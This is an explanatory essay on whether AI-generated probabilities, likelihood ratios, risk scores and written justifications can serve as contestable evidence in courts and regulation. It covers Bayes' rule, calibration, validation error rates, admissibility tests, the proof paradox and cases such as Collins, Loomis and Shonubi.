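# Can AI-generated probabilities and explanations serve as evidence that courts and regulators can inspect and contest?

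## What do AI systems offer as evidence, and what must a reviewer be able to do with it?

AI-generated evidence is output from an AI system that someone offers as a reason to believe a disputed fact or to make a decision. In criminal trials, prosecutors offer face-recognition matches and computed strengths of DNA matches. Some American judges read a score for the defendant's chance of reoffending before they set bail or pass sentence. Lenders reject applicants based on a model's estimate that they will default, and companies that want a product approved submit model predictions to regulators. A reviewer is anyone in these settings with a reason and the authority to test the output before it counts, whether a judge, the opposing party, the rejected applicant or the regulator.

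The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges, has a new chapter on AI. The chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), describes most AI applications as essentially tools for assessing probability. That is a fair first description, but the outputs are different kinds of claims, and an objection that defeats one kind may not affect another.

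### Four kinds of output

The simplest evidence an AI system can offer is a probability, a number from 0 to 1 attached to a claim, such as 0.7 that a borrower will default within two years. It is the system's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, based on all the information the system had.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true. Probabilistic genotyping programs, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, compute one for a DNA mixture, a sample that holds DNA from several people. A ratio of 10,000 means that the laboratory's result is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. The probability that the suspect contributed is a different number, and calculating it requires more than the ratio.

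Scores and categories are less specific than probabilities. A score ranks people. Credit scores do this, and so does COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A category such as "high risk" is a range of scores between cut-offs that somebody chose. A judge can learn very little from a score of 8 out of 10 without knowing how often people with that score went on to reoffend. Face recognition mostly belongs in this group too, because the software ranks stored photographs by their similarity to the one in question. Baker and Hobart stress that it seldom identifies anyone conclusively.

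An AI system can also offer a written justification, a text that gives reasons. In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze reports that police and lawyers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to summarise cases, draft digital forensic reports and analyse interviews with suspects. A reviewer can check each claim in such a text against the case file, but cannot tell from the file whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the conclusion. Afroze also raises the practical difficulty that a generative system may produce a different text the next time someone runs it on the same material.

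### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to the probability a judge or juror wants. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim are the same as a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new finding, on all the other evidence. The posterior odds are the odds after it.

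The manual's statistics chapter, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), gives an example using blood types. Blood at a crime scene and the defendant's blood are both type A. A type A result is certain if the defendant left the blood, and has a probability of 0.42 if a random member of the population left it, because 42% of people have type A. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.42, or 2.38. The chapter mistakenly prints 2.31, but the error doesn't change the rounded probabilities below. Starting from even odds, the finding raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's from 50% to 70%. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, it raises the probability to only 19%.

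Much larger ratios depend on the starting point just as heavily:

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.38 | 2.38 to 1 | 70% |
| 1 to 10 | 2.38 | 2.38 to 10 | 19% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

If the crime took place on a small island where a thousand other people could equally well have left the stain, the prior odds that the suspect left it might be 1 to 1,000. Multiplying them by the software's figure of 10,000 gives odds of 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the police instead found the suspect by searching a large database, and nothing else connects that person to the crime, the prior odds might be 1 to 1,000,000. The same figure then gives odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. A juror who mistakes 10,000 for the odds that the suspect left the stain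 will overstate those odds a thousandfold in the island case, turning 91% into near certainty. In the database case the juror will overstate them a millionfold, and the suspect is very probably not the source.

The laboratory cannot supply the prior odds, because they depend on the rest of the evidence in the case, such as alibis and witness testimony. Statisticians also dispute whether a juror may multiply their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio.

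### Inspecting, contesting and relying

A reviewer may need to inspect, contest, and rely on an AI system's output, and being able to do one does not ensure being able to do the others. Inspecting an output means seeing or testing how the system produced it. Contesting it means presenting grounds that would change the output or the decision based on it. Relying on it means acting on it with good reason to think it is accurate enough for the purpose.

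Suppose a laboratory has two methods of deciding whether two samples match. One is a neural network with millions of internal settings that no one can interpret as reasons. In a test on 30,000 pairs of samples like those in the case, all with known answers, it produced two false matches. The other method is a simple formula that multiplies the frequencies of the matching features. The network is harder to inspect but, on this record, safer to rely on. Anyone can follow the formula, but it may be badly wrong, because multiplying is correct only if the features are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others.

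In *Wilson v. State* (2002), a case about two infant deaths in one family, Maryland's highest court held that the trial judge should not have admitted probabilities multiplied in this way. To illustrate with invented figures, if each death has a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplication gives 1 in 1,000,000. But if a family that has lost one infant faces a 1 in 50 risk of losing another, the correct figure is 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times as high. The inputs to a sound formula can also be wrong. According to the statistics chapter, the FBI began distributing software for DNA match probabilities in 1999 in which 33 of about 1,100 frequencies were incorrect because of transcription errors. A correction was published in 2015.

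So inspection can show where an output is wrong, as with the slip in the blood-type example, but it does not establish that the output is right. To find such errors, the reviewer must examine the system that actually ran. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that a description of a method fits many possible programs and may omit thresholds, data processing and other implementation details that can change the result. Their example is FST, a DNA program whose source code left out some of the less informative genetic locations. An audit of the code revealed this omission, which the documentation did not mention.

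A reviewer needs still more information to contest a score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant could read his COMPAS score, check the answers and criminal history used to produce it, and correct any wrong entry. But because he could not see how the tool calculated the score, he could not show that it gave some correct entry too much weight. Afroze therefore argues that disclosing a score does not amount to an opportunity to challenge it, which would require access to the data, weights and validation studies.

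Cen and colleagues list seven things that the two sides in such disputes hold unequally, namely models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They note that, as a result, a party must show why it needs access but often cannot do so without already having it. They also observe that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A party without access to a model's internals might learn as much by running many test inputs through it, given enough computing power and the logs of past use. A secret model can therefore sometimes be challenged, though the substitute costs money and requires someone who knows how to use it.

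### Calibration, ranking and error rates

If reliance on an AI system isn't based on inspection, it has to be based on the system's record of performance. For probabilities, the relevant property is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the cases to which a well-calibrated system gives 70% turn out true. A single case can hardly refute a 70% forecast, because even a well-calibrated system's 70% forecasts fail about 30% of the time. A reviewer who doubts the figure needs the outcomes of many similar cases, which the developer or the agency using the tool usually holds.

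Ranking well is different from being calibrated. A system that predicts loan defaults ranks well if people who go on to default mostly have higher scores than those who do not. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter scores above a randomly chosen non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If 30% of a lender's applicants default, a model that assigns 30% to everybody is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Another model might assign 90% to a group that defaults 60% of the time and 50% to a group that defaults 20% of the time. It ranks the groups correctly, but both probabilities are far too high. A lender could still use it to rank applicants, but a court that read the 90% as a probability would overestimate the risk of default.

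For yes-or-no outputs, such as "match" or "no match", the record is an error rate from a validation study, which tests the method on cases whose true answer the experimenters know. A single accuracy figure can hide the rate that matters. The statistics chapter gives the example of a home pregnancy test advertised as 99.5% accurate. The company had tested 200 women, and the test was wrong about one. But 198 of the women were pregnant. Because only two were not, the company knew almost nothing about how often the test would report a pregnancy when there was none (a false positive).

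In another of the chapter's examples, firearms examiners compared spent cartridge cases. They correctly matched all 30 pairs from the same gun and correctly separated 45 pairs from different guns. They answered "inconclusive" on another 157 pairs, all from different guns. If those answers count as errors, the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 32%, but experts disagree about whether they should. Either way, the examiners made no false matches, the error a defendant would care about most.

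A method can have a false-match rate above zero even if a study finds no false matches. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 45 pairs, a true rate of 6.5% would still produce no errors about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% convention the study cannot rule out rates up to about 6.5%. Zero errors in 300 tests would still be compatible with a rate near 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a study with no errors is 3 divided by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, likewise noted in an addendum to its 2016 report on forensic methods that a study's size limits what anyone can conclude about the upper bound, and that the acceptable rate depends on context.

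For a reported match, the likelihood ratio is the rate of correct matches among same-source pairs divided by the rate of false matches among different-source pairs. If the false-match rate could be 1%, the ratio could be as low as 100 even for a method that never misses a true match. Under Bayes' rule, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 100 gives a probability of about 9%, compared with 91% for a ratio of 10,000. A reviewer cannot determine from 300 error-free tests which of these ratios applies.

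Testing a model on many cases does not help if they are the wrong cases. Developers commonly use internal validation, in which they hold back part of their own data and test the model on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease from chest scans, using a dataset in which the scans without COVID came from children. The models learned to tell children from adults instead. They would have passed internal validation, because the held-back scans would have had the same flaw. External validation, which uses data from another source, is better at catching such flaws, and the statistics chapter also calls for continued checks as conditions change. Afroze adds that the version a laboratory used in a case may not be the one researchers tested.

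### How a court receives it

Courts first decide whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder (the jury or the judge who decides the facts) may consider it. If it is admitted, the next question is its weight, or how much it should count.

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, so almost any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. Baker and Hobart therefore expect disputes over AI outputs to be mainly about reliability and whether the use suits the purpose. American courts have two main tests of reliability for expert evidence. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some states still follow in some form, the relevant scientific community must generally accept the method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge must decide whether the method is reliable, considering testing, peer review, error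 rates, controlling standards and general acceptance. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, amended in 2023, requires the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. A draft Rule 707 covers machine output offered without an expert.

The standard of proof is how strongly a party must establish its claim. Most civil claims need only be more likely than not, which is usually read as anything above 50%. Some, including many fraud claims, must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a number. These standards apply to the claim as a whole, not to each exhibit. A federal judge in a murder trial may therefore admit a DNA program's output after finding it more likely than not to be reliable,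 but the jury must still find guilt proven beyond reasonable doubt.

Once a court admits evidence, the opposing lawyer traditionally challenges its weight through cross-examination, questioning the witness in front of the fact-finder. The *Daubert* court recommended cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions for challenging "shaky but admissible evidence". *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), from the National Academies, explains that some readers wrongly took this to mean that judges should admit shaky expert opinion and leave its reliability to the jury. That mistake is serious with AI output because a lawyer cannot question a program, and the analyst who ran it may know the settings and input data but still be unable to explain why the network returned a particular answer.

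## Can a high probability alone prove something about one person?

If "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%, a statistic about a group could be enough to win a lawsuit against one of its members, even though nobody saw that person do anything. Lawyers call this bare, or naked, statistical evidence. Most people feel it should not be enough, and philosophers call this problem the proof paradox.

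Urbaniak and Di Bello set out the three standard cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the gatecrasher case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 got in free. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid, so the probability that any given spectator got in free is 50.1%. The organisers could apparently sue all 1,000 and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

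In the blue bus case, which the legal scholar Laurence Tribe discussed in 1971, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman, and there is no other witness. Blue Bus owns 80% of the town's buses and Red Bus owns the rest. In Charles Nesson's prisoner case (1979), 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. Nothing shows which prisoner did not take part, so each has a 99% probability of guilt.

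The paradox consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A party has proved its case if the evidence makes the claim probable enough, say above 50% in a civil case or 95% in a criminal one.
2. In these cases the evidence does make the claim that probable.
3. A verdict against the spectator, the bus company or the prisoner would still be wrong.

Courts have mostly accepted the third claim. Gardiner, in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, quotes a 1902 ruling from Maine's highest court that a plaintiff "must adduce evidence other than a majority of chances". Most philosophers agree, and therefore reject the first claim. Legal probabilists, who defend the use of probability in law, more often question the second, and a few reject the third.

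### People v. Collins

The best-known real case began in 1964, when somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description, but the identifications were weak. The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor and supplied a frequency for each feature: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product of these frequencies is 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple.

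In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six frequencies, and nobody had shown that the features were independent. Men with beards, for example, usually have moustaches too. The court also objected that, even with better data, the figure would estimate only the chance that a random couple fits the description and could not show which of the couples who fit it committed the robbery.

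An appendix to the opinion calculates the chance that more than one couple fit the description. Suppose 12 million couples could have been there, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting. There is about a 37% chance that none fits, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. At least one couple did fit, so the chance that there was another is 26/63, or just over 40%. That result depends heavily on the assumed number of couples. With 1 million couples, it would be about 4%.

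*Collins* is an imperfect example of the paradox, since its numbers were invented and the jury also heard other evidence. But even if every frequency were correct, the court's question of which matching couple committed the crime would remain. Tribe's article, *Trial by Mathematics*, warned more broadly that formulas would lead jurors to see their task as largely mechanical. That concern is a reason to keep equations out of the jury room, but it does not explain why Mrs Brown should lose despite an 80% probability in her favour.

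### What a witness adds

Most people would let Mrs Brown win if a witness who is right only 80% of the time said the bus was blue, but not if she could show only that Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) explained the difference by arguing that evidence against an individual must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact that this defendant caused the harm. The witness says "blue" because a blue bus was there, whereas Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever bus hit Mrs Brown.

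In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) use a counterfactual test instead. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been absent had the claim been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have said "blue", but the market shares would have been the same.

Honest mistakes are a problem for both accounts. Suppose the bus was red and a normally reliable witness says it was blue. No blue bus caused the testimony, and the testimony exists although the claim is false, so by either test it is no better than market-share evidence. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, object that jurors would have to know whether the defendant was liable before they could classify the evidence. Enoch and colleagues reply that evidence is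 individualised if it is sensitive when the claim is true, and Thomson could say the same about causation. Schmidt and colleagues think an account that doesn't need this revision is more convincing, but they don't show that the revision fails.

Enoch and Fisher's *Sense and "Sensitivity"* adds a practical argument, based on incentives, to the epistemic argument for why courts should care about sensitivity. A prisoner who expects a court to convict everyone in the yard on the 99% figure gains nothing by staying out of the attack, but if conviction requires a recording of the attacker, the prisoner can avoid it by staying out.

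Martin Smith's account (2018) avoids the problem of honest mistakes. On this account, evidence gives "normic support" to a claim if the evidence would need more explanation if the claim were false than if it were true. If a clear video shows a prisoner hitting the guard and the prisoner is innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as tampering. If a prisoner is innocent despite the 99% figure, nothing has gone wrong, because one of the hundred had to be innocent. A misleading video meets this test just as an accurate one does. A DNA match with no other evidence is the difficult case for Smith. A coincidental match with a stranger is extremely improbable, but coincidences don't need a special explanation, so the account seems to treat the match like the prison statistic.

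Other philosophers say that a verdict requires knowledge. Most people think that someone with one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know they will lose, even if they are almost certain of it. Sarah Moss (2018) argues that a degree of confidence can itself amount to knowledge. Jurors in a civil case must then be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must amount to knowledge. Jurors who have heard only the rodeo's count cannot rule out that this spectator is one of the 499, so on this view their confidence falls short. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every mistaken verdict would seem to fail this standard, however good the evidence. Moss can answer that jurors may know that liability is *probable* even when the defendant turns out not to be liable.

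In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher make the more serious objection that requiring knowledge for a verdict is "knowledge-fetishism". Suppose, to use invented figures, that verdicts based on witnesses are wrong 5% of the time and verdicts based on statistics 1% of the time. A court that relies on witnesses because it insists on knowledge accepts five times as many mistakes. A defender of the requirement can reply that a conviction publicly asserts that this person did it, and that nobody should assert what they do not know. Whether respecting that principle justifies the extra errors is a moral question that the analysis of knowledge doesn't answer.

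### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject the idea that jurors should estimate probabilities. Under their theory of relative plausibility, jurors compare the two sides' explanations, and in a civil case the better one wins. "A blue bus hit her" and "a red bus hit her" explain Mrs Brown's injuries equally well, so Blue Bus should not lose on market share alone. The theory fits how lawyers argue, and it spares jurors from choosing prior odds, which Allen and Pardo call "literally just made up by the decision maker".

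But people judge explanations partly by how common they are. A doctor who finds flu a more plausible cause of a fever than malaria is using a base rate. If jurors may also use base rates, the blue bus is the more plausible culprit and the paradox returns. Otherwise, the explanation they judge better may be the less probable one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that the two theories aren't really rivals, because probability describes what a sound verdict must achieve, while the complaints about invented numbers and arbitrary thresholds concern particular procedures for achieving it. This answers those complaints but leaves open whether 80% is enough in Mrs Brown's case.

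The same paper takes up another of Cohen's objections, the conjunction paradox. If a plaintiff must prove two independent claims and each has a probability of 70%, each is more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. According to the paper, the paradox disappears if jurors compare the probabilities of rival accounts. Under Edward Cheng's proposal (2012), for example, "both are true", at 49%, is more probable than "only the first" at 21%, "only the second" at 21% or "neither" at 9%. However, this result depends on splitting the defence's position into three separate accounts. If the defendant argues only that at least one claim is false, that single account has a probability of 51%.

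### What legal probabilists can say

Legal probabilists can explain where the standard of proof comes from, which their critics seldom attempt. Convicting is justified if

P(guilt) / P(innocence) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one.

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the probability of guilt must exceed 90% to convict. If errors in either direction are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. Probabilists can also object to some statistical verdicts because of their consequences. A court that always ruled on market share would make Blue Bus pay for every unwitnessed accident, though it causes only about 80% of them, and Red Bus would pay for none. This argument doesn't apply as easily to the rodeo and prison yard cases.

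Another reply concerns how much evidence there is. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence about it. By weight he meant the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points, which is not how courts use the word. A coin that has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses and a coin nobody has tossed may both get a 50% probability of heads, but the evidence about the first has far more weight. Dale Nance (2016) argues that a defendant should not lose if evidence that one would reasonably expect to see is missing. Mrs Brown might have looked for a timetable, a driver's log or paint on her coat. David Kaye suggests that jurors should treat such thin evidence as suspicious and lower their probability accordingly. This works well for the blue bus, but in the other two cases the evidence is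 thin because the example was set up that way, and neither the rodeo's organisers nor the prosecutor has failed to look for more.

Probabilists can also doubt that 50.1% is the right number. Every person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the problem of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is the probability for a smoker who exercises. Similarly, a spectator at the rodeo might also belong to the group of people who have never trespassed before.

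The problem affected the sentence in *United States v. Shonubi*. Customs officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract, and the prosecution said he had made seven earlier trips. Its expert took the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at JFK, drew sets of seven at random 100,000 times, and calculated a 99% chance that the earlier trips had brought in at least 2,090.2 grams. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors there had no record of smuggling heroin. On statistical tests of relevance, the smugglers are a better comparison group than the toll collectors. But a defence expert argued that couriers carry more as they gain experience, so the amounts seized might overstate what a beginner carries. The tests could not settle that dispute, and the data did not record how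 many trips each smuggler had made. The federal appeals court eventually ordered a sentence based only on the 427.4 grams.

Critics of the reference class reply point out that it would also count against witnesses whom courts do hear. A nervous witness who gives a detailed description, for example, belongs to several classes with different error rates. Probabilists who accept the point may conclude that the intuition behind the paradox is mistaken. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that statistical and eyewitness evidence may differ in how visible the risk of error is. In a version of the prisoner case, the risk is stated as 4%, while nobody has calculated the risk in a conviction on eyewitness testimony. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, objects to judging courts by norms meant for individual inquirers, and argues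 in another paper that philosophers should reconsider even the blue bus case for reasons of justice. Experiments confirm that people distrust bare statistics, but can't establish whether that distrust is justified.

### A DNA match and a reoffending score

*Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) traces part of the unease about algorithms in court to the same intuition, that a finding about many people like you is not a finding about you. Two machine outputs are useful tests of how far this intuition applies. In a DNA cold hit, police find a suspect by searching a database, and the match is almost the only evidence. A reoffending score, such as Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, is based on what people with similar records did later.

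| Account | DNA cold hit | Reoffending score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Passes if the suspect left the DNA | Fails as a group statistic, though some inputs, such as drug use, may cause reoffending |
| Sensitivity | Passes, since without the suspect's DNA at the scene a match would be very unlikely | Fails, since the score would be the same for someone who will not reoffend |
| Normic support | Fails for Smith, passes for Schmidt and colleagues | Fails, since many high scorers do not reoffend |
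| Knowledge | Depends on whether jurors may ignore a coincidental match | Fails, since the person may be one of the exceptions |
| Relative plausibility | Passes unless the defence has a good rival explanation | Does not apply easily, since there is no past event to explain |

Most of the accounts separate the two, but less cleanly than the table suggests. Schmidt and colleagues use the case of Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for a 1977 murder in California. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Starting from odds of 1 to 800,000, based on a rough count of California's Black male population at the time, they calculate a probability of guilt above 99.9999999999%. To show that this is more than a bare statistic, they appeal to inference to the best explanation. They argue that Chubbs's innocence would need more explanation than his guilt, because one chain of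 events explains the match if he left the DNA, while any other explanation needs a second person, a second chain of events and an enormous coincidence.

But the structure of the two explanations doesn't depend on the match probability. Another laboratory had earlier estimated that 1 Black person in 10,000 would match the same DNA. With the same starting odds, that gives odds of 1 to 80, or a probability of about 1%. The innocent explanation still requires a second person and a coincidence, but it is now much more likely than the other explanation. Schmidt and colleagues do include the improbability of a chance match in their argument, but then the evidence is sufficient because of the probability, and normic support was meant to be an alternative to probability.

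Not every cold hit meets the criminal standard. The legal scholar Andrea Roth gives the example of a DNA profile that 1 person in 180 million shares, where any of California's 18 million men could be the source. The odds that the matching man is the source are 10 to 1, or 91%, which is below a 95% threshold. Even a certain match shows only whose DNA it is. A Missouri appeals court accepted an uncorroborated match as sufficient, but only on the condition that the location, quantity and type of the DNA were inconsistent with casual contact.

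In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) try to distinguish the two kinds of evidence differently, using only probability. Suppose people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population. Dividing 80% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of 80 against a suspect with a record. They argue that this ratio supports only the generic claim that the suspect commits burglaries at some time or other. For *this* burglary, the court needs the share of previous offenders among people who commit burglaries like it, which is usually unknown. A fingerprint on the stolen goods, by contrast, is evidence about a particular act at a particular time and place.

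The distinction is useful, but the argument goes too far. In the paper's example, previous offenders commit between 40% and 95% of burglaries, depending on the neighbourhood and the time of day. If they make up 1% of the population, the likelihood ratio would be between 40 and 95, which is strong evidence in every setting. It would drop to 1 only where previous offenders were no more common among burglars than among everybody else. The evidence therefore has value even when the exact ratio is unknown, so a court that wants to exclude it probably needs a reason of fairness as well.

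One such reason concerns where the evidence comes from. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, ask whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. A predictive policing program that relies on historical crime data fails this test, and a reoffending score that draws on arrest records may fail for the same reason. A camera that records offences as they happen passes. A DNA match would presumably pass too, although Black men are greatly overrepresented in American DNA databases and so are more exposed to cold hits, including false ones. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the general problem with an imaginary society in which witnesses tell the truth but will testify only against Black defendants. The trials are biased even though each testimony is a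 genuine trace of the crime.

The two outputs are also used to answer different questions. A future offence has left no trace, so a rule that admits only traces would exclude every prediction. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that this is why people object less to profiles before trial, when a judge deciding on bail asks whether the defendant will commit any offence, not a particular one. Schmidt and colleagues are stricter about sentencing. They would not let a score like Loomis's justify a severe sentence, though they would accept a mother's statement that her son has been in a downward spiral for years, because it would then be surprising if he did not reoffend. But her prediction also relies on how people in such spirals usually behave, and nobody has measured how often she is right. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would instead put the burden on whoever uses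 the score, since average accuracy doesn't show that a rule suits the individual defendant.

Alex Stein (2008) argues that evidence should support a verdict only if it has survived scrutiny specific to the case. A cold hit is clearly easier to scrutinise in this way than a risk score. A suspect can say that the laboratory mixed up the samples, that the DNA got there innocently, or that he was in another state that day, and each claim is about an event that someone can investigate. A defendant whose record the score reflects correctly can only argue that the comparison group or the model is wrong, because the predicted offence has not happened.

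## What does a forensic likelihood ratio say, and how can it be challenged?

A suspect who disputes a DNA match, a voice comparison or a shoeprint must also respond to the number an expert attaches to it. Most forensic statisticians want that number to be a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the findings are under each hypothesis. A laboratory can study those probabilities, but it has no basis for setting the prior odds. *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, therefore argues that experts should provide only the ratio and leave the prior odds to the court.

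The statistician I. J. Good also gave a mathematical argument for the ratio. Let x be the probability of the finding if the prosecution's hypothesis is true, and y its probability if the defence's is true. Suppose the value of the finding depends only on x and y. Adding an irrelevant fact with probability θ, such as a coin landing heads, changes the two probabilities to θx and θy, but it can't change the value of the evidence. Only functions of x/y stay the same whatever θ is, so the value must depend only on the ratio.

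### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the likelihood ratio as the odds that the prosecution's hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio of 101 means that the match is 101 times more probable if the tab came from the jacket than if it didn't. It doesn't follow that the tab is 101 times more likely to have come from the jacket than not.

The figure of 101 comes from *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025), which uses a real murder case with some details changed. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and a year later police found a similar one in the defendant's backyard. A manufacturer had ordered 5 million zippers of that kind for the state, and Cuellar guesses that the state also had 500 million of other kinds. If the tab came from the jacket, a match is certain. If it came from elsewhere, the probability of a match is 5 million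 out of 505 million, or about 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 101. A prosecutor who commits the fallacy presents that 1% as the probability that the tab came from elsewhere. But if every tab in the state was equally likely to end up in the yard, the prior odds that it came from the jacket are 1 to 505 million, and multiplying by 101 gives posterior odds of 1 to 5 million.

Those prior odds are too low for a real trial, because they ignore whatever led the police to this backyard. With them, the guess of 500 million also does less harm than Cuellar fears. If the true number were 50 million, the ratio would fall to 11 and the prior odds would rise to 1 to 55 million, so the posterior odds would still be 1 to 5 million. But the guess does affect the result for a juror who takes the prior odds from other evidence. If those odds are 1 to 10, a ratio of 101 gives a probability of 91%, while a ratio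 of 11 gives 52%. The defence should therefore ask where the number of other zippers came from.

### Choosing the two hypotheses

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, and changing either hypothesis can change the ratio enormously. Suppose a clean DNA sample matches a suspect and shows two different variants at each of ten independent locations, where each variant has a population frequency of 10%. A random person has both variants at a given location with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02, so the ratio is 50 for each location and about 100 quadrillion for all ten. If the rival hypothesis is instead that the suspect's full brother left the sample, the probability that he has both variants at a given location is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.02)/4, or 0.305, because brothers inherit from the same parents. The ratio is then 3.3 for each location and about 140,000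 for all ten.

A juror may think that the source could be either a brother or a stranger. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the general formula:

LR = (sum of wᵢ × Lᵢ over the prosecution's scenarios) / (sum of wⱼ × Lⱼ over the defence's scenarios)

L is the probability of the evidence in a scenario, and w is the scenario's share of the prior probability on its side. If the brother accounts for 1% of the prior probability on the defence's side and unrelated people account for the rest, the ratio in the DNA example is about 14 million. The expert's number therefore includes a judgement about the rest of the case, so the roles of expert and court are less separate than supporters of that division suggest.

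The hypotheses can also concern different questions. *Algorithms on Trial* (Sallavaci) describes a hierarchy of them, from lowest to highest: whose DNA is in a sample, which body fluid it came from, what activity left it there, and whether the defendant committed the offence. DNA software addresses only the lowest levels. A ratio of a billion for the hypothesis that DNA on a knife is the defendant's may be very weak evidence that he held it, if he shared a kitchen with its owner. Both hypotheses can be false, because experts needn't choose a pair that covers every possibility. When the defence offers no account, the expert may propose one, but should evaluate the findings again if the account changes. A defendant can therefore challenge a ratio without seeing the software's code, by naming a more plausible alternative source of the DNA.

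### From a similarity score to a ratio

Programs that compare voices or faces often use a neural network to turn each recording or photograph into a list of numbers. They then calculate a similarity score from how close two lists are. This score isn't a likelihood ratio. To convert it into one, developers run the program on many pairs that they know come from the same person or from different people. They then divide how often the score occurs among same-person pairs by how often it occurs among different-person pairs.

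Lund and Iyer demonstrate the method on fingerprints. They generated 10,000 artificial fingers, degraded one print of each, and had a standard matching program score 10,000 same-finger pairs and 100,000 different-finger pairs. A score of 13 was about equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio was near 1. A score of 20 was about ten times as common among same-finger pairs, and a score of 6 about ten times as common among different-finger pairs. No different-finger pair scored above 36, so dividing the observed frequencies for a score of 37 gives infinity. An analyst who wants a finite number has to fit a curve and extend it beyond the data. The choice of curve then determines the ratio for the highest scores, which are the most damaging to a defendant.

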